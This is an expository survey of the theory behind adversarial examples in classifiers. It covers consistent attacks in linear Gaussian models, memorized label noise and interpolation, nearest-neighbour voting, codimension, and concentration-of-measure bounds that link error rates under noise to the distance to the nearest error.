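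If ε is held fixed instead, robustness requires much more data than accuracy. For an accurate classifier, √(1 − m²) is about π times the standard error, which is at best 0.44·d/n. At that rate, consistent attacks become rare only when n is well above 1.4·ε·d^(3/2), whereas a low standard error requires only that n be a large multiple of d. This assumes that the formulas still hold when n/d grows with d. The ratio between the two requirements contains a factor of √d, as in the two-Gaussian sample-complexity bounds.

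### The algorithmic gap and the statistical gap

Vilucchio and colleagues give two reasons why the alignment falls short of 1. The algorithmic gap is the alignment lost by using the chosen training method instead of the best possible one. The statistical gap is the misalignment that remains even with the best possible method at a given n/d.

In the worked example, the best possible method reaches m = 0.99 with 98,000 examples, and the statistical gap alone leaves 52% of inputs with a consistent attack. Ridge regression on the same number of examples has a standard error of about 8%, and more than three-quarters of inputs have a consistent attack. A better method could remove the difference between these two proportions, but not the 52%.

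For this reason, Vilucchio and colleagues call consistent attacks an irreducible statistical phenomenon under their assumptions, meaning that no training method can eliminate them at a fixed n/d. They still become rarer as n/d grows.

The argument depends on the prior, the distribution the true weights are drawn from. It holds for continuous priors, such as a normal distribution, because a finite number of yes-or-no labels per weight cannot determine a real number exactly. If every true weight is +1 or −1, there are only 2^d possible rules, and n labels can distinguish at most 2^n of them. Exact recovery is therefore impossible when n is below d, but it can be possible when n is only modestly larger than d.

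Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) reported such a jump in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. For weights of ±1, generalized approximate message passing, an algorithm that uses knowledge of the prior, learns the rule perfectly once n/d exceeds about 1.49. Perfect learning is possible in principle at somewhat lower ratios, but they left open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve it there. Ordinary logistic regression did not learn the rule perfectly near 1.49, even with a tuned penalty. In that range the statistical gap is zero, and all remaining vulnerability comes from the choice of algorithm.

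Vilucchio and colleagues also mention sparse priors, under which most true weights are zero, as a possible way to avoid this fragility. Sparsity alone should not be enough in this model. Even if the learner knew which weights were nonzero, it could not determine their exact values from a finite number of labels per weight if these values varied continuously.

### What more data and robust training change

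Vilucchio and colleagues followed all three measures as n/d increased, for both l2 and l-infinity attacks, tuning the penalty and the strength of adversarial training. All three measures fell steadily. Robust error and consistent robust error started from the same values, but consistent robust error fell faster.

Robust error and consistent robust error also have different limits. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, proved that robust error levels off at a positive constant whenever the attacker has any budget. In the basic model with ε = 1/√d, this constant is 68%, the share of inputs within ε of the true boundary. Consistent robust error, however, goes to zero. A researcher who plotted only robust error could therefore mistake a property of the task for a failure to learn.

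In a linear model with weight vector w, a worst-case l2 perturbation of length r lowers each training input's score for its true label by r‖w‖. Adversarial training can therefore subtract this amount and minimize the usual loss, which is similar to penalizing long weight vectors. For other attacks, the matching penalty uses a different norm, such as the l1 norm for l-infinity attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend the matching penalty because it limits how much an attacker can exploit w⊥.

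With plentiful data, however, adversarial training may add nothing. Tanner and colleagues proved that when all features are of one type, the robust errors of adversarially trained and ordinarily trained classifiers differ by at most a constant times d/n, whatever the training strength. This is because the direction of w\* is best both for accuracy and for resisting l2 attacks, and the length of w does not affect the sign of the score.

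The results changed when the data had two blocks of features that were equally useful but not equally robust. Protecting the less robust block during training lowered boundary error but raised standard error, even with unlimited data. When attacks were weak enough, boundary error fell by more than standard error rose, so robust error fell. Protecting all directions equally also worked well, because the less robust features benefit most from it.

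Tanner and colleagues then varied the directions in which the attacker was strongest. When these directions were on average orthogonal to the true weights, strong enough adversarial training drove boundary error to zero without reducing accuracy. When they were aligned with the true weights, stronger training eventually reduced accuracy more than it improved robustness. Consistent attacks fall under the orthogonal case, which suggests that defending against them need not make a classifier less accurate.

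In the regression problem that Javanmard and colleagues studied, both the length and direction of the weight vector matter. The most robust predictor is a shrunken copy of the true weights, so it loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs even with unlimited data. Adversarial training approaches the best possible trade-off between robustness and accuracy as the number of examples per dimension (n/d) grows. When examples are scarce, it also improves accuracy on unaltered inputs, because shrinking the weights reduces estimation noise. At ten examples per dimension, this benefit had almost disappeared, and stronger adversarial training soon made accuracy on unaltered inputs worse.

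### Models with more parameters than they need

In the basic model, the learner observes exactly the variables that determine the label. To study overparameterization, Vilucchio and colleagues let d hidden variables determine the label and gave the learner p noisy features derived from them, with one weight per feature. The attacker perturbs the hidden variables. In the proportional regime, learning in this model is equivalent to training a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values.

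More data lowered all three error measures at every level of overparameterization tested, but the curves for different levels crossed, so no one level was best for every amount of data. With n/d fixed, extra features left robust error and consistent boundary error roughly constant or slightly higher, while consistent robust error fell. Since consistent robust error is the sum of standard error and consistent boundary error, standard error must have fallen too. The larger models therefore made fewer ordinary mistakes, but attackers could overturn about as many of their correct answers, or slightly more. Reporting only one of these measures could make overparameterization look helpful or harmful, depending on the measure.

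When they replaced the linear model with a trained two-layer network of 256 hidden units, using 1,000 hidden variables and between 1,000 and 16,000 features, consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, while consistent robust error rose or fell depending on n/d. The same happened with images of handwritten zeros and ones, and of sandals and ankle boots. The researchers needed a known true score, so they labelled the images with a linear classifier they had fitted to random features of the pictures. The image experiments therefore did not test the theory on realistic labels.

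Vilucchio and colleagues derived an approximation for p/n tending to infinity in which the trends reverse, so that consistent robust error rises and consistent boundary error falls. This prediction is doubtful. In the approximation, the alignment shrinks to zero, which would bring standard error to 50%. But logistic regression with a very strong penalty amounts to averaging the label-weighted inputs, and in the same model that average keeps a fixed alignment as p grows because the noise in the extra features cancels out. With n/d = 2, the standard error of this average would settle near 23%. The network experiments, which went up to eight features per training example, showed no reversal either.

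Javanmard and colleagues studied a different kind of growth, in which the number of weights equals the number of input dimensions. With little or no adversarial training, error on unaltered inputs peaked when the number of weights was close to the number of examples and fell again after that, a pattern called double descent. Stronger adversarial training moved the peak towards larger models.

### What linear Gaussian models leave out

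The true boundary in the basic model passes through the densest part of the data, so a typical input is only 1/√d away from it. Classes of photographs seem to be much further apart, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a wide margin can remove the dependence on dimension. The 52% figure may therefore not apply to image classifiers.

Real inputs also vary much more in some directions than in others. Vilucchio and colleagues studied the case where variance falls off as a power of the direction's rank and the true weights lie along the direction of greatest variance. For a fixed alignment, consistent attacks became rarer as the variance concentrated in a few directions, because typical inputs then lay further from the model's boundary. For the same amount of misalignment, classifiers were more vulnerable when their misaligned weights lay in low-variance directions than in high-variance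 ones. An error in a low-variance direction does little harm to ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can still move inputs in that direction.

Deep networks learn their own features, but the learner cannot do so in either the basic model or the version with extra features. The basic model also has no non-robust features that a consistent attacker could use, because only the direction w\* predicts the label, and a consistent attacker may not move along it. Every consistent attack in the basic model exploits estimation noise by construction, so the model can show how much harm such noise could do, but not whether it causes the fragility of real networks.

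## How wrong labels and gaps in the sample create nearby errors

In linear models, sampling noise spreads over all the weights. A more flexible model can also memorize the noise in individual training points. If a training photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", a flexible classifier can learn to answer "dog" for that photograph and almost no other cat photograph. The classifier is then wrong in a small region around the photograph, and an attacker can alter a similar cat photograph so that it falls in that region.

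### Fitting every training label

A model interpolates when it reproduces every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks usually come close to this. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) showed that an interpolating model can still have low error on unperturbed inputs, although statisticians had long taken interpolation as a sign of a bad model.

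The simplest interpolating rule is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, it mislabels about 10% of new inputs, however large the sample. Other interpolating rules make far fewer errors. Belkin and colleagues studied one that divides the space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) with training examples at the corners. It averages the corner labels, weighted by the new input's position within the simplex.

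Suppose one corner of a d-dimensional simplex has a wrong label and the other d corners have correct ones. The averaging rule errs only where the mislabelled corner has more than half the weight. That region is a half-size copy of the simplex, with 1/2^d of its volume. The nearest-neighbour classifier errs on about 1/d of the volume. In 20 dimensions, the averaging rule errs on about one millionth of the volume, and the nearest-neighbour classifier on about 5%.

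The pockets can still lie close to every input. Belkin and colleagues considered interpolating rules whose standard error approaches the lowest possible value as n grows, on a bounded population where any label has some chance of being wrong. For any distance, however small, a large enough sample will very probably leave every input within that distance of an error, even though the total probability of the errors goes to zero. These errors resemble the dense pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suggested. Tanay and Griffin found that this suggestion lacked a mechanism, and memorizing wrong labels is one.

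### How many wrong labels are enough

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, worked out how much data this takes. Their theorem assumes that there are B balls of radius ρ in the input space such that

- the balls together contain at least a share c₁ of the probability,
- each ball contains at least c₂/B,
- all inputs within a ball have the same true label.

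Each training label is flipped independently with probability η. If

n ≥ (B/(ηc₂)) · ln(B/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the sample has a robust error of at least c₁ for perturbations of size 2ρ.

Each training example has probability at least ηc₂/B of landing in a given ball and receiving a wrong label. The probability that this never happens in n draws is at most exp(−ηc₂n/B), and the condition on n makes these probabilities add up to at most δ over all B balls. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every ball contains a mislabeled example. Each input in a ball is within 2ρ of such an example, and any interpolating classifier, whatever its type, errs at that example.

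For example, suppose 100 separate balls each contain 0.9% of the probability, and 1% of labels are wrong. The table shows a lower bound on the average robust error of every interpolating classifier.

| Training examples (n) | Expected wrong labels per ball | Minimum robust error, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 50,000 | 4.5 | 89% |
| 84,500 | 7.6 | 90% |

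In the last row, the theorem's condition holds with δ = 5%. Standard error can be zero in every row, because a classifier could be right everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points.

### Why more data can make this worse

Estimation noise in averaged weights fades as n grows, because more right labels outweigh each wrong one. But an interpolating model fits every wrong label, no matter how many right ones surround it. The number of pockets of error around mislabeled examples grows in proportion to n, so the distance from a typical input to the nearest pocket shrinks.

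Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, proved a version of this for models that predict a quantity, where random measurement error takes the place of wrong labels. With n training points in d dimensions, interpolation (fitting the training data exactly) adds a term of order nr^d to the squared error under an attack of size r, as long as nr^d is small. The quantity nr^d is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Once r is above about n^(−1/d), the attacker can usually reach at least one training point, and the error stops falling as n grows. For somewhat larger attacks, the error rises without limit as n grows, which they call the "curse of sample size". The result covers every method that fits the training data to within a fixed multiple of the noise, whatever the network's architecture. Methods that leave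 somewhat larger training errors, of order √(log n), avoid this added error.

In a simulation with one input variable and an attack of size 0.1, the squared error under attack of a smoothing method that does not interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12 as the sample size n increased from 80 to 300. Over the same increase, the error of an interpolating method that performs nearly optimally without an attack rose from 1.23 to 2.25.

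The exponent in n^(−1/d) also limits the effect, because halving the distance to the nearest wrong label takes about 2^d times as much data. That is four times as much in two dimensions and about 10^30 times as much in a hundred. Consistent with this, Peng and Yang found that extra dimensions can protect an interpolating model. They trained a network on 300 cars to predict fuel economy from weight and horsepower. As training went from 30 to 1,000 passes through the data, the network's standard squared error rose by 14%, while its error under attack rose from 1.31 to 3.04. With all seven inputs, the relative increase under attack was smaller.

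### Wrong labels in image datasets

Sanyal and colleagues tested their theorem on a simple image task. They made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the images of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its robust error stayed low. When the noise was strong, the network could tell individual images apart and fitted every label. For a range of flip rates, its standard error stayed near zero while its robust error at ε = 0.25 jumped. The wrong labels therefore raised robust error only when the network memorized them.

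Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation. Early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, there were far fewer adversarial examples than at the end. On the full MNIST dataset, robust error again rose sharply with the share of random labels, while standard error rose much more slowly.

Adversarial training only partly resists fitting wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or 9,000 images. Standard training fitted all of these labels. An adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them relabelled, so it must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

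The theorem does not explain the size of these effects. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a more general version that does not require every ball to contain a single class. The number of examples it needs is proportional to the number of small balls that cover the data. For MNIST and perturbations of 0.2, the paper very roughly estimates this at 10^784, yet the effect appeared with about 50,000 images.

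No better bound can hold for all populations and classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a classification problem on a high-dimensional sphere where a classifier can fit 1.01^d examples, some of them mislabelled, and still have a robust error close to zero. The examples are so far apart that almost no other points lie near the tiny pockets around the mislabelled ones.

They also checked whether real images behave as if they had few dimensions. In the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, a network reached 80% robust error at a perturbation of about 0.004 when 10% of labels were random, and at about 0.001 when 70% were. If the density of wrong labels alone set the robust error, a sevenfold increase in density would shrink the necessary perturbation by a factor of 7^(1/k) in k dimensions. The perturbation shrank by a factor of four, which gives k ≈ 1.4, but photographs surely vary in more than two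 ways. Trained networks must therefore make their pockets much larger than fitting the labels requires.

Real labelling mistakes also do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal used a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. A network that fitted all these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, whereas the same rate of random errors clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours for an attacker to start from. These results are strong evidence that ordinary labelling mistakes are a minor cause of image classifiers' fragility, and Sanyal and colleagues concluded that removing wrong labels does not make a network robust.

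### Memorization without wrong labels

A network can also memorize examples that are correctly labelled but unusual. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that were hardest for networks to learn. In adversarial training, lowering the learning rate after 100 passes through the data let the network start fitting these images under attack. Its robust accuracy on test images then began to fall rapidly, while its accuracy on the easiest training images did not change. In standard training, test accuracy fell only slightly at the same point. Leaving out hard images for the rest of training improved test accuracy in both cases, but more in adversarial training. These findings concern how much robustness adversarial training loses through memorization, not why ordinary networks are fragile in the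 first place.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorization by how well random labels can be predicted for the training images. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet kept 16.6% accuracy under a multi-step attack with ε = 1/255. Adding a penalty on memorization during training improved accuracy under every attack tried. The penalty may also have smoothed the network in other ways, so we can't attribute the gain to reduced memorization alone.

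Adversarial vulnerability can have more than one cause, and in the MNIST experiments wrong labels clearly added to it. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers that memorization is not the source because other research traces the vulnerability to non-robust features, but that research does not rule out memorization as another cause. For datasets with ordinary labelling mistakes, though, the human-label experiment supports a conclusion similar to the survey's.

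Interpolation can hurt robustness even when every label is right and no example is unusual. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studied linear regression with more dimensions than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training finds the shortest. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the examples span only half of the dimensions, and the fitted weights keep only the part of the true weights that lies in that half. The fitted weights therefore point partly in the wrong direction. If the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have a component of length ½ along them and another of length ½ orthogonal to them.

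A consistent attack can use only the orthogonal part. Shrinking all the fitted weights by a fifth reduces this part but moves the prediction further from the truth on average. By Donhauser and colleagues' formula, this raises standard squared error from 0.50 to 0.52 but lowers squared error under attacks of length 0.4 from 0.77 to 0.73. They proved that penalizing long weight vectors, which prevents interpolation, lowers the error under attack in this way although it does not help standard error. The harm here comes from estimation noise in directions missing from the sample, not from pockets around individual points. Donhauser and colleagues saw the same pattern in small networks, which were more robust when training on carefully cleaned images of 1s and 3s stopped early.

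### How many neighbours should vote

Nearest-neighbour classifiers make it possible to distinguish the effects of too little data from those of the population itself, because the number of neighbours that vote, k, controls how much the rule averages. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, analysed the case without wrong labels. Suppose the closest points of two classes are 2R apart and the attacker moves an input by ε < R. A single neighbour is then enough to classify the attacked input correctly if every possible input has a training example of its own class within 2(R − ε). The attacked input is at most ε + 2(R − ε) = 2R − ε from a training example of its own class, and at least that far from anything in the other class. All the vulnerability in this case comes from gaps in the sample, so enough data removes it.

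Wrong or ambiguous labels reverse the result. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) showed the rule is then not robust when k is a small constant, but becomes robust when k is at least of order √(dn log n). With 10% of labels wrong, a group of 11 neighbours has a wrong majority only about 0.03% of the time, which hardly affects standard error. In a large enough sample, however, such a group will exist near every input, and an attacker can search for it. If k grows fast enough with n, wrong majorities disappear except where the classes are almost equally likely, and the vulnerability that remains near those places is a property of the population distribution.

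A classifier can stay fragile with unlimited data, even when the population allows a robust one, because it relies on too few examples at a time. The number of examples that need to vote on each prediction grows with dimension. Ignoring constant factors, this number is √(dn log n), or about 41,000 for a dataset of CIFAR-10's size (n = 50,000 and d = 3,072). A vote among four-fifths of the dataset would mostly reflect which classes are most common.

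### Directions that the sample does not cover

Wrong labels and missing directions can together create adversarial examples. Paleka and Sanyal describe data that lie on a line in a plane, with a few mislabelled points. A classifier could fit each wrong label with a T-shaped error region whose narrow stem touches the line only at the mislabelled point. Standard error is then practically zero, but an attack can push any input under the wide bar of the T off the line and up into the bar, where there are no data to correct the classifier.

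Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that this freedom is a main source of adversarial examples even without wrong labels. They model each class as an s-dimensional surface inside the d-dimensional input space, and call d − s the codimension. A classifier can make no errors on the surface without being right anywhere else, but to be robust it has to be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface, which extends in all d dimensions.

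They compared the volume of this tube with the volume of the balls of radius ε around the training points, the regions that adversarial training checks. For ε = 1, covering the tube takes at least about ((d − s)/2π)^(s/2) training points per unit of surface volume. This number grows exponentially with s and, for a fixed s, as a power of d. If the surface is a flat square with sides of length 20, 225 training points are enough to put every point of the square within distance 1 of one of them. Covering the tube around the same square in 502 dimensions takes at least about 32,000. With s = 10 and d = 1,010, covering the tube takes at least about 10^11 training points per unit of surface volume.

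A classifier does not always need this coverage. Suppose two classes lie on flat surfaces a distance of 2 apart, and an attacker moves an input 0.9 towards the other class, just short of the midpoint. The nearest-neighbour classifier is still right if every point on the input's original surface has a training example from that surface within 0.63, whatever the value of d, because the classifier extends each label straight outwards from the surface. For flat surfaces, a method that is reliable only inside balls around its training points needs at least 2^(s/2) times as many examples to be equally robust.

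This vulnerability is not strictly a sampling fluctuation, because even unlimited data from the population would lie on the surfaces. The classifier's outputs elsewhere would still depend on how its training method extends labels to regions without data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the argument on two concentric circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The circles were densely sampled throughout, yet ordinary networks became steadily less robust as codimension grew. In two dimensions, 88% of the adversarial perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of straight off the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but this is no evidence for the argument, because nearly every random direction in 501 dimensions points almost straight off a circle.

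They also trained networks adversarially on points from two parallel planes. With 450 training points, attacks smaller than the training ε still succeeded, and more easily at higher codimension. Increasing the sample to 6,498 points made the network more robust, but still less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

The advantage was less clear on MNIST. At ε = 0.5, attacks designed for an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier still labelled 78% of the same images correctly. Attacks designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it but not the network. Some of those altered digits had begun to look like the other class to people, so not all of the successful attacks were consistent.

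## Why rare errors can lie close to most inputs

Noisy weights, memorized labels and gaps in the sample all cause a classifier to make errors on some inputs, but they do not determine how far a typical input is from the nearest error. On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, that distance must be small, whatever the shape of the error region.

### Where the area of a sphere lies

Any axis through the centre of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions defines an equator, the set of points whose height (their coordinate along the axis) is zero. A band that reaches 0.09 to either side of the equator contains 9% of the sphere's area in three dimensions and about 95% in 500 dimensions.

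The squares of the coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1. With 500 coordinates, the average square is 1/500, so a typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size. When the number of coordinates d is large, each coordinate of a random point is approximately normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The sphere looks the same from every direction, so a random point lies near almost every equator.

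Suppose a classifier on the unit sphere is wrong on a cap, the part of the sphere above a certain height. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the area is a small patch around the pole, and the average straight-line distance from a random point to the patch is about 1.2. In 500 dimensions, so little of the area is near the pole that a cap must reach down to a height of about 0.10 to contain 1%. Nearly all other points are near the equator, just below the cap's edge.

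### From an error rate to a distance

A cap is the best case. A theorem from the 1970s establishes that, among all regions with a given share of a sphere's area, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point. Scattering the same errors over many small patches only brings more points close to one of them. Gilmer and colleagues used this theorem to bound the distance for every possible classifier:

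1. Let μ be the error rate on the sphere. Replace the actual error region with a cap of the same area, which can only increase the average distance.
2. The cap starts at height a/√d, where a is the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ.
3. Near the equator, the surface runs almost parallel to the axis, so a point at height t is about a/√d − t from the cap.
4. The average of t is zero, so the average distance to the nearest error is at most about a/√d.

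Their proof includes an extra factor of √2, which allows for points well away from the equator. The factor is unnecessary in high dimensions. The curve without it closely matched the distances they measured from a million random points to actual caps.

| Error rate (μ) | a | Greatest average distance, d = 500 | Greatest average distance, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
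| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 0.14 | 0.031 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 0.19 | 0.043 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5.20 | 0.23 | 0.052 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 6.71 | 0.30 | 0.067 |

Making the classifier more accurate increases the greatest possible average distance to an error very slowly. At d = 500, raising it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. With a 1% error rate, at least half of all points are within about 0.10 of an error and 99% are within about 0.21, so no large group of inputs is far from every error.

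The argument requires only that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier gets some of them wrong. Other theorems extend the idea beyond this distribution.

### Errors that 20 million tests missed

Gilmer and colleagues tested the bound on their two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. Their attack moves a point in small steps that increase the network's loss, and after each step it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre. A point's true class depends only on this distance, so every misclassified point the attack finds still belongs to its original class, which makes the attack consistent.

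This restriction matters because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. Without it, an attacker could move a point on the inner sphere straight outwards by slightly more than 0.15 and change the answer of even a perfect classifier whose boundary ran midway between the spheres. But the moved point would be in the gap, where the population has no inputs and so no true labels.

The network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 10 million new points from each sphere without a mistake. But when the attack started from random points on the inner sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart, about seven times as far.

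The researchers also plotted the network's classifications on flat slices through the space. On a random slice, the boundary ran almost exactly midway between the two spheres. On a slice containing two directions that the attack found, the network assigned an entire circle of the outer sphere to the inner class. A circle has no area on a sphere in 500 dimensions, and even the region close to it has very little, so random test points almost never land there.

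The bound only partly explains the average distance of 0.18. A cap of errors at that average distance would cover about 0.003% of the inner sphere, so the network would have misclassified nearly 300 of the 10 million test points, but it misclassified none. With an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the bound would allow an average distance of 0.23, so this network's errors were closer than geometry required.

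Networks in a wider comparison came closer to the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three architectures, five amounts of data (from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply) and four random starting points for each combination. They measured each network's error rate and average distance to an error at several stages of training. The distance was always close to the maximum possible for the measured error rate, even for a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In this range, architecture and sample size affected robustness almost entirely through the error rate, as the concentration claim predicts. The comparison excludes the most accurate networks, which made too few errors to count in a million random tests.

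The effect also depended on dimension. When the researchers trained the two-layer network in 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually stopped finding errors. In 100 dimensions, it found errors at an average distance of about 0.7, and in 500 dimensions, at 0.18. These results agree with the predicted effect of dimension but don't isolate it, because the networks' error rates were too low to measure and may have differed.

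### A boundary whose mistakes cancel out

The quadratic network is simple enough to show where such errors come from. Its hidden units square their inputs. If the axes are rotated suitably, the network assigns a point z to the outer sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² > 1.

The boundary is an ellipsoid, and each coefficient αᵢ sets its width along one axis. The sum is exactly αᵢ where axis i meets the inner sphere, so αᵢ can be at most 1. It is 1.69αᵢ where the axis meets the outer sphere, so αᵢ must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

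All 500 fell within the range when the network received fresh points throughout training. When it was trained on a fixed set of one million points, 325 fell outside the range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

A network can get most of its coefficients wrong and still almost never err. Suppose the coefficients are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.4, which puts about 330 of them out of range. For a random point on the inner sphere, the sum is a weighted average of all 500 coefficients, and every weight zᵢ² is small. The sum averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, because coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. The probability that it exceeds 1 is around 10⁻²⁰. But an attacker can shift a point's length towards the axes with high coefficients. Direct calculation shows that a move of about 0.3 along the sphere is enough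 to reach an error from a typical point.

Sampling fluctuation pushed the trained network's coefficients out of range. An ellipsoid in 500 dimensions has 125,250 parameters, so one million examples provide only about eight per parameter. Random tests did not reveal the damage because, by concentration of measure, typical points have no large coordinate along any axis.

More data helped this network, but the training objective also contributed to the errors. In another run, the researchers started the network from a perfect boundary and continued training. Its average test loss kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and this can happen even while some of its coefficients drift out of range.

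Errors can also arise because a network is too small. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres in 2,000 dimensions. At least 1,000 of its coefficients must be zero, so it misclassifies some points on the outer sphere however much data it is trained on. Its estimated error rates were still only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. The sphere bound applies whether errors come from a small sample, an imperfect objective or a limited model, so closeness to an error is not by itself evidence that sampling fluctuation caused the error.

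### Noise around a single photograph

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region for handwritten digits that lies much further from typical digits than a real network's errors do. Adding Gaussian noise to a photograph avoids this difficulty because researchers know the distribution of the noisy copies exactly, even though they don't know the distribution of photographs.

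If the boundary near the photograph is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d along any given line. To cross the boundary, a random perturbation must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the shortest attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that this also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the relation to other kinds of noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*.

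Fawzi and colleagues tested this by restricting an attacker to a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The shortest successful attack should then be √(d/m) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. They tested four networks, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average length was within 10% of the prediction, even for subspaces with only 1% of the dimensions. At 1%, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long, which can still be hard to see.

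Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the relation into a prediction from error rates. Let the noise have standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and let a classifier mislabel a share μ of the noisy copies of a photograph. If the boundary is flat, its distance from the original photograph is

D = aσ,

where a is again the value that a standard normal number exceeds with probability μ. With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, D is about 0.23.

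The dimension d does not appear in this formula, but it determines the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. In three dimensions, that length is typically 0.17, so an error at a distance of 0.23 would be unremarkable. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 5.5. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 colour values, it is about 39, or 167 times the distance to the boundary. The noisy copies lie close to a sphere around the photograph, and a flat boundary cuts a cap from that sphere, so the formula is the sphere bound scaled to a radius of σ√d.

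### How well the prediction held

To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies of each test image. They then used a multi-step, gradient-based attack to search for the error closest to the clean image. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and others with noise or adversarial training.

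Most images fell close to the line for a flat boundary. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies (σ = 0.08) of one panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.25, and an attack found one at 0.19. For one CIFAR-10 image, the formula predicted roughly 0.1 and the attack found an error at 0.16. The formula therefore gives the right scale but not the exact distance. It also applies to only one wrong class at a time. An attack that could produce any wrong label found an error only 0.024 from the panda.

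These results count against the idea that adversarial examples must lie in isolated pockets. In the slices that Ford and colleagues plotted, an error found with noise and one found by an attack often lay in the same connected region, which had a nearly straight edge. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) infers from networks' resistance to random noise that their decision boundaries are simple near typical inputs.

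The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the counterpart of the cap theorem for Gaussian noise, guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies themselves are within aσ of an error, whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary. Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each copy. For all five networks, the median distance to an error was close to aσ, the largest median the theorem allows.

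The guarantee does not cover the clean image at the center of the noise distribution. Suppose a classifier for CIFAR-10 images errs only on the longest 1% of noise vectors with σ = 0.1. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.16 from an error, while the clean image is about 5.7 from one. Measurements show that real networks do not behave like this, but the theorem does not rule it out.

Adversarial training can break the link between errors under noise and adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network departed furthest from the flat-boundary line, and its errors were further away than predicted. On MNIST, adversarial training made a network more robust to small perturbations but reduced its accuracy under noise with σ = 0.3 from 96.9% to 78.2%. Ford and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to thresholding, the shortcut Schmidt and colleagues described, which makes the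 boundary far from flat.

### When random noise finds nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that random noise can fail to reveal fragility. Their simplest theorem concerns an input at distance ε from a flat boundary. If a tester adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the input, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

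½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For any fixed ratio r/ε, this shrinks exponentially as d grows.

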